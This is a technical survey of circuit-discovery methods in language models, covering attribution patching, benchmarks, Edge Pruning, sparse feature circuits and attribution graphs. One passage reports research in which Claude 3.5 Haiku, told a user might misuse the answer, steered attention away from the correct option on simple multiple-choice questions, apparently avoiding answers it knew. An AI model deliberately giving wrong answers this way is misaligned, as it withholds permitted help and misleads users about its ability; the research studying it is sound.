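| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, ranked by signed score | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
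| EAP, ranked by absolute score | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

With default settings, JuntaLearner is clearly better than EAP on removal, but its average advantage over exact patching is at most 0.01, so searching over sets gained little over patching heads one at a time on these tasks. The advantage was clearer in Llama-3.1-8B, where JuntaLearner beat every attribution baseline on all three measures with the tasks pooled. Tuning the settings separately for each task and measure raised the average removal score to 0.67, but the researchers chose those settings using the same scores they reported.

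The paper's main evidence that sets matter comes from comparing shrinking sets with training on one head at a time. In a statistical model fitted to the training runs, the estimates were better for shrinking sets on every model and measure. But each estimated improvement was smaller than its standard deviation, so the evidence is consistent but weak.

JuntaLearner's strongest result is its speed in the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where training on the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. Exact patching needs one run per head per prompt pair, which comes to 102,400 runs for 1,024 heads and 100 pairs. JuntaLearner's number of runs depends on the training steps, the sets per step and the prompt pairs, so adding heads does not increase it directly. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than exact patching. The training times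 exclude the search for default settings, which covered 158 configurations on Llama alone.

Despite the striking change in the name movers' scores, the three default settings pin no witnesses. Pinning every eligible head lowered the estimated removal, faithfulness and specificity scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores. *Slaying the Hydra* suggests that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, but does not test this.

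The main experiments also search only attention heads, so they cannot find redundancy between MLP layers, such as that in Greater-Than. A smaller comparison on a public benchmark included whole MLP layers and the embedding, but nothing as small as a neuron. In a model with millions of neurons, even a set of 1,000 would rarely contain both neurons of a redundant pair, so the search would probably need many more steps or much larger sets.

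## How an approximate circuit is tested

A method for finding circuits can succeed in four ways: its scores can match exact patching, its circuit can match one that researchers traced by hand, the circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour, and repeated runs can return the same circuit. Success in one way does not guarantee success in another. EAP recovered hand-traced circuits well even though its scores agreed only weakly with exact patching. A method can also make the same error on every run, as EAP does when it misses both edges into an OR gate.

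### Overlap with a known circuit

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well it recovered hand-made circuits. Hanna and colleagues tested whether EAP's circuits also reproduce the model's performance, and found that they don't always, even when they overlap heavily with hand-made ones. On IOI, with logit difference as the metric, the faithfulness of EAP's circuits levelled off at about 0.6, where 1 means GPT-2 small's full performance. On subject–verb agreement, where EAP misses the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, its circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges.

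Overlap gives every component the same weight and can ignore how the components connect. A single missing edge barely changes the overlap but can make a circuit fail completely. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits.

Exact patching scores do not guarantee a faithful circuit either. On IOI, circuits built from exact scores quickly passed 0.8, while EAP-IG did no better than EAP. But on hypernymy, where the model must continue "diamonds, and other" with a word such as "gems", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit by 2,000 edges, and neither set of exact scores did as well. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about this result because the circuit may have scored well by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

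They also ran each task's circuit on other tasks and measured how much the circuits overlapped, dividing the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The circuits for hypernymy and for naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on hypernymy.

One overlap figure cannot predict both results, because overlap is the same in either direction. If a circuit of 58 components lies wholly inside one of 100, their overlap is 0.58, but only the smaller circuit is missing components that the other has, 42 of them. The hypernymy circuit was in fact much larger than the others.

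Across all pairs of tasks, the correlation between component overlap and cross-task faithfulness was 0.86. Much of this is unsurprising, since circuits that share almost no components rarely perform each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits usually do. Overlap is least informative at intermediate values, where a researcher would most want to use it.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

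Faithfulness scores are hard to compare across papers when each paper uses its own prompts, models and circuit sizes. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) standardizes these choices. One of its two tracks covers circuits. Researchers can develop a method on public data and then submit circuits for scoring on a private test set. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public sets.

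| Task | Language models |
|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits | Llama-3.1 8B |
| Multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer in the prompt | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| School science questions, easy set | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| School science questions, hard set | Llama-3.1 |

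The benchmark tests GPT-2 small only on IOI because the model gets no more than 10 per cent of the answers right on any other task. It also includes a model that the researchers trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so that they could check edges directly against that circuit.

What these circuits explain depends on how the prompts are corrupted. For the multiple-choice tasks, Mueller and colleagues change the answer symbols or the order of the options. Wu and Barez object that patching then mostly traces how the model matches an answer to its symbol. A circuit can score well on the science questions without containing the parts of the model that hold scientific knowledge.

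Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(G) − F(∅)),

where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the model with everything patched. If the full model scores 4, the fully patched model −1 and the circuit 3, then f is 4/5, or 0.8. A circuit that scores 9 has an f of 2, because nothing limits the ratio to 1.

They calculate f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model to all of it, and plot it against size. Two numbers summarise the curve:

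- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

CPR favours methods that find components that help the model answer correctly. CMD penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse, so it suits a researcher who wants the whole mechanism, including parts such as the negative name movers.

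The next table gives CMD for some of the methods. The last row uses the slower form of integrated gradients, which moves the activations of one layer at a time. Exact patching took too long to run on the larger models.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | Hard science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
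| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, layer by layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG did best on average by both measures. On CMD, EAP-IG averages 0.068 and plain EAP 0.075 across the eleven published results for each, a tiny lead that comes entirely from IOI in Qwen-2.5. In Llama-3.1, the largest model, EAP matched or beat EAP-IG on four of the five tasks, so the extra backward passes in EAP-IG seem to gain little there, at least on CMD.

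Exact patching has no linearisation error, but on IOI in Qwen-2.5 its CMD was more than three times EAP's. It also did worse than random edges at recovering the known circuit in the specially trained model. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was slow, and testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when thousands are patched together. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, so they are weak evidence that interactions between edges alone caused the failure.

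### Matryoshka Attribution and scores far above 1

Mueller and colleagues' results are no longer the best on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well in a competition built on the benchmark. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported first place on the private test set, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

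Their method, MAttr, learns one score for each component or edge. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a circuit size k at random, with every size equally likely.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's activation blended between its normal value and its corrupted value, according to its weight.
4. Adjust the scores to raise the logit difference.

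A single training run ranks the components for every circuit size, and each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones. Earlier methods of this kind trained a separate mask for each size and needed a penalty to keep the circuit small.

The reported average of 5.6 is evidently a CPR, which Arora and colleagues describe as the benchmark's main measure. A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so an average of 5.6 means the circuits produce a far larger logit difference than the model does. MAttr's training rewards this, because step 4 keeps raising the logit difference even after it passes the model's value. The ranking is good evidence that MAttr finds components that favour the right answer, but it is a poor measure of how closely its circuits resemble the model.

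Arora and colleagues themselves criticize CPR because a very high f at one circuit size can make up for poor values at others. They also note that large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because f rises from roughly 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

They also propose compactness, which measures how often the circuit still prefers the right answer to the corrupted prompt's answer and gives more weight to small circuits. MAttr's lead is less clear on this measure, where it scored above or just below integrated gradients, depending on the type of component. Drawing small values of k more often in training put MAttr ahead but lowered its CPR somewhat. This makes sense because, when every size is equally likely, only about one training step in a hundred uses less than 1 per cent of the components.

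### How the summary can reverse a ranking

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose the circuit recognition score (CRS), which also favours small circuits:

CRS = Σ wⱼ · min(1, fⱼ) / Σ wⱼ,

where fⱼ is the faithfulness at the j-th circuit size and the weight wⱼ depends on the spacing between sizes on a logarithmic scale. The benchmark's ten sizes are spaced almost evenly on that scale, so CRS is close to a plain average of the ten values, each capped at 1. The four sizes up to 1 per cent of the model get about 39 per cent of the weight in CRS, compared with 1.4 per cent in CPR.

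One paper compares two faithfulness curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. On the early curve, even the smallest circuits recover some of the behaviour. On the late curve, faithfulness stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1 per cent of the attention heads, and then rises above 1.

| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
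| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The late curve does better on CPR and CMD, and the early curve does better on CRS by a much wider margin. Someone trying to work out what each head does needs a small circuit, so the early curve is more useful to them. But because CRS is capped, a circuit with three times the model's logit difference gets the maximum score. Publishing the whole curve avoids having to choose between these metrics.

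The same problem affects the comparison between MAttr and JuntaLearner, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, on the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the model. JuntaLearner did far better on CMD. Its values of 1 − CMD added up to 9.1 out of a possible 12, while MAttr's added up to 1.0. MAttr's average CMD was therefore about 0.92, which is worse than the score of around 0.7 for random edges in Mueller and colleagues' tests. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because those tests ranked edges and this one ranked whole components. MAttr led again on CRS because its curve rises earlier.

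These figures come from a rival's test of MAttr, but they are consistent with each method's training objective. MAttr patches everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does. JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself and looks for the largest loss. Across the main experiments' fifteen combinations of model and task, MAttr beat JuntaLearner's default settings on faithfulness in eight. JuntaLearner did better on removal in twelve and on specificity in thirteen.

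### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Circuits can also change with the data used to find them. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), found that scores from gradient methods such as EAP-IG vary widely between inputs. Wu and Barez found that, on IOI in GPT-2 small, only 30 to 50 per cent of the edges in single-prompt circuits also appeared in a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts.

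Seth and colleagues, however, report that EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP give highly stable circuits when the data are resampled. Both findings can be true, because averaging removes much of the variation between prompts. If the scores on different prompts vary independently, the standard deviation of their average over 256 prompts is a sixteenth of that of a single score. The average may be stable even if it doesn't describe any individual prompt well.

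Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their main task, the model had to copy a sequence, so that given "A B C D … A B C" it should predict D. They built prompts from tokens in four bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a control group that followed the tokens' natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five groups on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

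The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. However, edges found in only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the copying intact. Comparing only the edges could therefore wrongly suggest that the model handles rare words with a separate mechanism.

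Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits, which were again interchangeable. Redundancy can explain this, since ACDC keeps only one of two interchangeable edges, and a small change in the prompts can change which one it keeps.

These results could also have arisen if the tests could not detect real differences. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue indicated whether to copy from the prompt or answer from memory. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the tests could reliably detect an accuracy advantage of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so smaller differences may exist. The circuits also did not separate token positions or features within a component,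 where specialisation could still occur. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

Whether the researchers could detect differences between circuits depended on how strictly they tested them. Suppose a circuit includes one of a head's 200 outgoing edges. An edge-level test keeps that edge and patches the other 199. A source-level test keeps all 200, so the circuit's score includes the effect of connections that ACDC removed. The source-level test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which made incomplete circuits look faithful and hid the differences between them. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs to get a more stable circuit.

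### Large circuits and imprecise searches

When a method returns a circuit of several hundred thousand edges, either the model's computation is spread that widely or the search has failed to find a smaller circuit. Wu and Barez tested which explanation holds on single prompts. The usual faithfulness ratio works badly on single prompts because its denominator can be close to zero. For one marketing question, the model's metric was −0.04 on the original prompt, −0.16 on the corrupted prompt and 0.10 with only a 5,000-edge circuit intact. These values give a ratio of 2.15, which is not very informative.

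They replaced it with normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

NDF = 1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|, 1),

where each term is the metric for that run. NDF is 1 if the circuit matches the model and 0 if it misses by at least the gap between the original and corrupted prompts. In the marketing example, the circuit misses by 0.14 and the gap is 0.12, so its NDF is 0.

Wu and Barez suspected that EAP-IG separates important edges from trivial ones only roughly, so that small errors decide whether a small circuit works. Their remedy, Best-of-N, tries several slightly different rankings:

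1. Have GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Score every edge with EAP-IG, separately for the original and each paraphrase.
3. Build a circuit of the chosen size from each of the ten sets of scores.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method found circuits of 5,000 edges, 0.3 per cent of the model, with an average NDF of 0.4. EAP-IG on the original question alone did not reach that score even with 300,000 edges. The task was almost certainly the astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, because Wu and Barez ran this model on astronomy and multiplication, and only their multiple-choice experiments went up to 300,000 edges.

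The size of EAP-IG's circuit was therefore largely an artefact of the search, at least for an NDF of 0.4. On the same questions in Llama-3.2-1B, EAP-IG still did poorly with 1,000 steps, which make the integration more accurate. Best-of-N with nine paraphrases took about as long as EAP-IG with 500 steps.

Best-of-N chooses its circuit using the same question and score that it reports, so luck could account for part of the result. Wu and Barez checked this in Llama-3.2-1B by taking the best of ten random circuits. These stayed near an NDF of 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 edges, while Best-of-N averaged about 0.6 with 5,000, a gap too large for luck alone to explain. Wu and Barez also found some small, faithful circuits by adding random noise to the original scores, without any paraphrases, which supports the idea that EAP-IG's ranking was close but not precise enough.

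A separate experiment tested whether circuits with a high NDF are useful for changing the model. On prompts such as "The nurse said that", GPT-2 small often prefers the stereotypical pronoun. For 32 such prompts, Wu and Barez switched off gender-related sparse autoencoder features identified through either the best or the worst of ten circuits. Switching off the features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst. The best circuits also gave a larger reduction per feature, so their advantage did not come only from containing more features.

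At an NDF of 0.4, the average error is still at least 60 per cent of the gap between the original and corrupted prompts. The experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows that a small circuit can partly account for an answer, but a circuit that matches the model closely might need far more than 5,000 edges.

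## Circuit studies on models above a billion parameters

Researchers have analysed circuits in models with billions of parameters since at least 2023. Some of the larger experiments, such as Kramár and colleagues' patching of neurons in Pythia-12B, only tested search methods. Fewer studies have tried to explain what the parts of a large circuit do.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The model must answer each question with a letter from A to D, which smaller models in the same family can't do. The table shows accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt, first when the model names a letter and then when the researchers score the text of each answer.

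| Model size | Naming the letter | Scoring the answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model has some of the knowledge but picks letters no better than chance. It also fails a synthetic test that requires no knowledge, only matching an option to a given word fragment. Lieberum and colleagues therefore treated choosing the letter as a separate skill. They studied how Chinchilla does this and left open how it works out which answer is true.

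To find the components involved, they first measured each component's direct effect on the logits. The final logits are approximately the sum of contributions from every head and MLP layer, so multiplying a component's output by the model's final matrix gives its share. They then subtracted each component's average contribution across the four letters, since raising all four logits equally doesn't help choose between them. If a head adds 2.0 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.2 each to C and D, the average is 0.7 and its net contribution to A is 1.3.

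One forward pass gives these shares for all 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, which avoids most of the computation that patching requires. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80 per cent of the positive direct effect. The researchers then patched those 45 exactly. When they copied the outputs of all 45 at once from a prompt with a different correct letter, Chinchilla mostly switched to that letter.

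This was denoising, which attributes to late components the effects of everything that feeds into them. The 45 components are therefore the end of the circuit, and the result gives little indication of how much lies upstream. Direct and total effects also agreed only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this. Later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, or the patch may trigger self-repair.

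### What the correct letter heads do

The researchers sorted the 32 heads by where they attend from the last token. "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. "Single letter" heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whatever the answer, and "uniform" heads attend to all four about equally. "Amplification" heads occur late in the model and seem to strengthen information already there. The boundaries between these groups are blurred.

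"Content gatherer" heads attend to the text of the correct answer and move information from it to the last token, where it enters the queries of the correct letter heads. The clearest example is head 18 of layer 24, which has a modest direct effect and a very large total effect. The correct letter heads need this information because "(B)" comes before the text of answer B in the prompt, and a transformer of this type can only pass information forwards, so the label position cannot contain the answer that follows it. A head could also work by elimination, since a label position can hold information about the answers before it, and one head may do something like this.

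Lieberum and colleagues then asked what the queries and keys represent. They collected both from 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and looked for the directions along which the vectors varied most. Three directions captured roughly 65 to 80 per cent of the variance. When they rebuilt the queries and keys from those three alone, the heads worked as well as before. The keys formed four tight clusters, one per letter, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct letter pointed towards the matching cluster.

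Four cluster centres span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted, so any head that distinguishes four labels would need three dimensions. The more informative result is that the heads needed nothing else from those vectors to make this choice.

The directions might represent positions in a list ("first item", "second item" and so on) or the letters themselves. The researchers tested this by changing the prompts. Replacing the line breaks with semicolons, or removing the introductory sentence, made no significant difference. With random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which measures how little probability the model gives the correct letter. The vectors still pointed in roughly the same directions but were shorter. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did the task badly and the correct letter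 heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The heads appear to use a general feature for position in a list, mixed with something specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a few lines of pseudocode for such a head but warned that the variable names are only approximately correct. They could not say how the head would treat a mixed set of labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

The Chinchilla study covers less of its circuit than the IOI study does, but it examines one class of head more closely. It doesn't explain the 13 MLP layers, most of which strongly favour one or two letters, or the early layers that prepare the labels. The researchers describe their results as noisy and at times contradictory. They also found that the model uses largely the same components on the synthetic questions, which is good evidence that the circuit serves multiple-choice questions in general, not only the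 six exam topics.

### A learned mask over the edges of a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, searched for whole circuits in CodeLlama-13B, at the level of individual edges. Their method, Edge Pruning, gives every edge a trainable number z between 0 and 1. The receiving component gets

z × (clean output of the sender) + (1 − z) × (corrupted output of the sender),

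so an edge with z = 1 is intact and an edge with z = 0 is fully patched. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts all the z values together to keep the model's output close to the original, measured by KL divergence, while a penalty pushes the number of intact edges down. At the end, a cutoff such as 0.5 turns each z into a decision to keep or drop the edge.

EAP scores each edge with all the others intact, but Edge Pruning evaluates each edge while others are also being removed. Edge Pruning takes a lot of memory because it must store every component's output separately. An ordinary residual stream adds the outputs together, but in Edge Pruning each receiving component needs its own mixture of them. The run on CodeLlama-13B used 32 H100 GPUs.

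In GPT-2 small, on an IOI set with 30 templates, Edge Pruning was slower than EAP with 200 examples but much more faithful. For circuits of equal size, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, ACDC about five hours and EAP 21 seconds. With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning took 51 minutes and EAP more than three hours, because Edge Pruning used a fixed number of training steps while EAP had to score every example.

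The CodeLlama task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The researchers ran the search once on prompts with an instruction and once on prompts with three solved examples. "Agreement" in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Agreement, instruction | Agreement, examples |
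|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

Circuits with less than 0.04 per cent of the edges nearly match the full model's accuracy on the prompts used to find them. Accuracy somewhat overstates how closely they match the model's outputs, because the first circuit is only 2.75 points less accurate than the model but disagrees with it on 10 per cent of prompts. If every output is True or False, the circuit was wrong on about 6.4 per cent of prompts where the model was right, and right on about 3.6 per cent where the model was wrong.

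Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The circuits share 653 edges, while two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one on average. This is weak evidence, though, since any two circuits that read the same tokens and write to the same logits should share some edges. The overlap between two searches on the same prompts would be a better comparison. That overlap might well be below 100 per cent, because Edge Pruning tends to keep only one of two interchangeable edges. Such redundancy would also mean that the true overlap between the circuits is greater than 653 edges. The cross-tests are stronger evidence, since each circuit scored far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing when tested on the other's prompts.

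Nobody has explained what the 1,041 edges compute. Bhaskar and colleagues formed a conjecture after examining one small region and left a full description to future work. They add that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation.

### From heads and neurons to learned features

One response to unreadable components is to change the unit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, in Pythia-70M and in the larger Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder rewrites an activation x as

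x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where each v is a fixed direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Both the features and the error ε become nodes. The researchers scored them with attribution patching or integrated gradients and kept the nodes and edges above a threshold.

They also used a circuit to make a classifier rely far less on gender. They trained the classifier to predict a person's profession from a short biography, using data in which gender revealed the profession. They then read through the features in its circuit, judged which ones concerned gender and switched those off. This needed only labels that a person could understand, not new training data or a full account of how the features interact.

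The weak point is the error term ε, because an error node can have a large effect on the answer but by construction has no label. The circuit may fail if the researcher patches the error nodes, but if they stay intact, an unknown part of the model contributes to the answer.

### Attribution graphs

*Sparse Feature Circuits* still used gradients to estimate the effects of patches in the original model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues instead built a second model in which those effects are linear. They developed the method on an 18-layer language model, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic then offered to customers.

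The nonlinear parts of a transformer are the MLP layers, the softmax that sets the attention weights, and the normalisation of the residual stream. The method deals with them as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLP layers. It is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
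2. Run the original model on the prompt of interest and record its attention weights and normalisation factors.
3. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values.
4. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP layer, add the difference back as a constant. This constant is an error node.

With the attention weights fixed, a head only takes a weighted sum of the values at earlier positions, which is a linear operation. The normalisation only multiplies by a constant. Between one feature and the next, there is now nothing nonlinear, and the input to a target feature t is a plain sum:

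input to t = Σ aₛwₛₜ + contributions from tokens and error nodes + a constant,

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is a number fixed for this prompt. The product aₛwₛₜ is the weight of the edge from s to t.

Suppose feature s has an activation of 5 at an earlier word. A head attends to that word with a weight of 0.6, and its matrices pass on half of the signal that t responds to. The edge from s to t then has a weight of 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5. If another feature contributes 0.7 and an error node contributes 0.8, the total input to t is 3.0, ignoring the constant. A little over a quarter of that input comes from the error node, which has no known interpretation.

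According to its PyPI page, *circuit-tracer* is an open-source version of the method, and the nodes of its graphs are the active features, error nodes, input tokens and output logits. The software computes each node's direct effect on the features and logits that follow. Users can then set features to other values and observe the model's output. This step is necessary because the graph describes one fixed run and each feature still has its own activation function, so the edges do not show how the model would respond to a large change.

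The best-known example in the companion paper is a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model's output changed to "Sacramento". A shorter route also led from Dallas to Austin without the Texas features, so the two-step explanation covers only part of the computation.

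### What the replacement model leaves out

Edge weights inside the replacement model have no linearisation error. The approximation now lies in the differences between the replacement and the real model. Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, used without error nodes or recorded attention, matched the real model's most likely next token on only about half of the prompts. Error nodes ensure that each graph adds up to the real model's output by supplying whatever the transcoder missed. The transcoder might also compute the same MLP output in a different way from the real model, which only interventions on the real model can reveal.

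Fixing the attention weights leaves another gap, which RelP shares. The resulting graph can show what a head copied from one word to another, but not why the head attended there. For IOI, it would omit the S-inhibition heads. In Chinchilla, it would show the correct letter heads copying "B" but omit the content gatherers, which explain why the model chooses B.

Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of the work, lists the same gap among the method's limits. It reports that the graphs give satisfying insight on about 25 per cent of prompts, and that they are harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output. Published examples come from that 25 per cent, so they overstate how well the method should be expected to work on a new prompt. The researchers also judge for themselves what counts as "satisfying insight", and a graph that satisfies them may still be incomplete,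 as the second route from Dallas to Austin shows.

More people can now test the method because Anthropic released the tools for other models, with a library written by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. Anthropic also published some graphs that its own researchers had not yet analysed. According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts such graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind worked together on replications and extensions.

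### Explaining where a head attends

Anthropic's researchers have since worked on the attention gap. An attention score is the product of a query and a key. If the query is a sum of features with activations fᵢ, and the key a sum of features with activations gⱼ, the score splits into pairs:

score = Σ fᵢgⱼcᵢⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is a fixed number that depends on the head. A positive cᵢⱼ means that the two features together attract attention, and a negative one means that they repel it. A pair contributes nothing unless both features are active, so each term behaves like an AND gate.

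Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) used this kind of analysis on multiple-choice questions in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 129 two-option questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. Random guessing would give about the same figure, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model was avoiding the right answer or could no longer identify it.

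The attention scores suggest avoidance. The researchers found harm-detecting features in the keys and refusal-related features in the queries. These features interact negatively and lower the attention on the correct option, so the heads that normally pick it out no longer do. Weakening a single refusal feature in the queries restored accuracy to 93 per cent.

This intervention reverses most of the effect, which is good evidence that the feature matters. It doesn't show what activates the feature or how the model selects the other option. Goel and colleagues published the work as an informal update, which Anthropic asks readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

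### Whether a circuit carries over to a larger model

If circuits found in small models also existed in large ones, researchers could do the slow work of explaining them just once. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found circuits for simple tasks such as IOI and Greater-Than at many points over 300 billion tokens of training.

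Models of different sizes learned the tasks, and developed the types of attention head that support them, after similar amounts of training. The particular heads could change during training, so that one name mover head might weaken and another take over its role. The overall algorithm stayed the same throughout these changes and was much the same across model sizes. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

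A researcher could therefore expect to find name movers in a new Pythia model, but would have to search for them in that model. The evidence comes from only one model family, trained on the same data in the same order, and the largest model tested is about a twenty-fifth the size of Chinchilla. The IOI explanation from GPT-2 small also did not fully apply to GPT-2 medium, which is another reason for caution.

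Researchers also can't use small models to study abilities that only larger models have, such as choosing the letter of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Lieberum and colleagues call it an open question whether different models use the same algorithm. Chinchilla and Claude 3.5 Haiku both seem to have heads that attend to the correct option, which suggests a common solution, but the two studies used different units of analysis and nobody has matched the two models' heads.

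### Goodfire's case for neurons

A model's own neurons avoid the error terms that come with features learned by a second network. Researchers had largely given up on neurons as units because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are more usable than their apparent polysemanticity suggests. The paper, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs.

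The first experiment tested how many neurons matter at once. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of its range.

They then sorted those strong activations by what the neuron was doing, tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the others. This standard differs from asking whether all the texts that activate a neuron look alike, since texts on different subjects can lead to the same computation.

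Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A model given the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- The researchers removed a neuron and substituted values predicted from its description. In the range where it activates strongly, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
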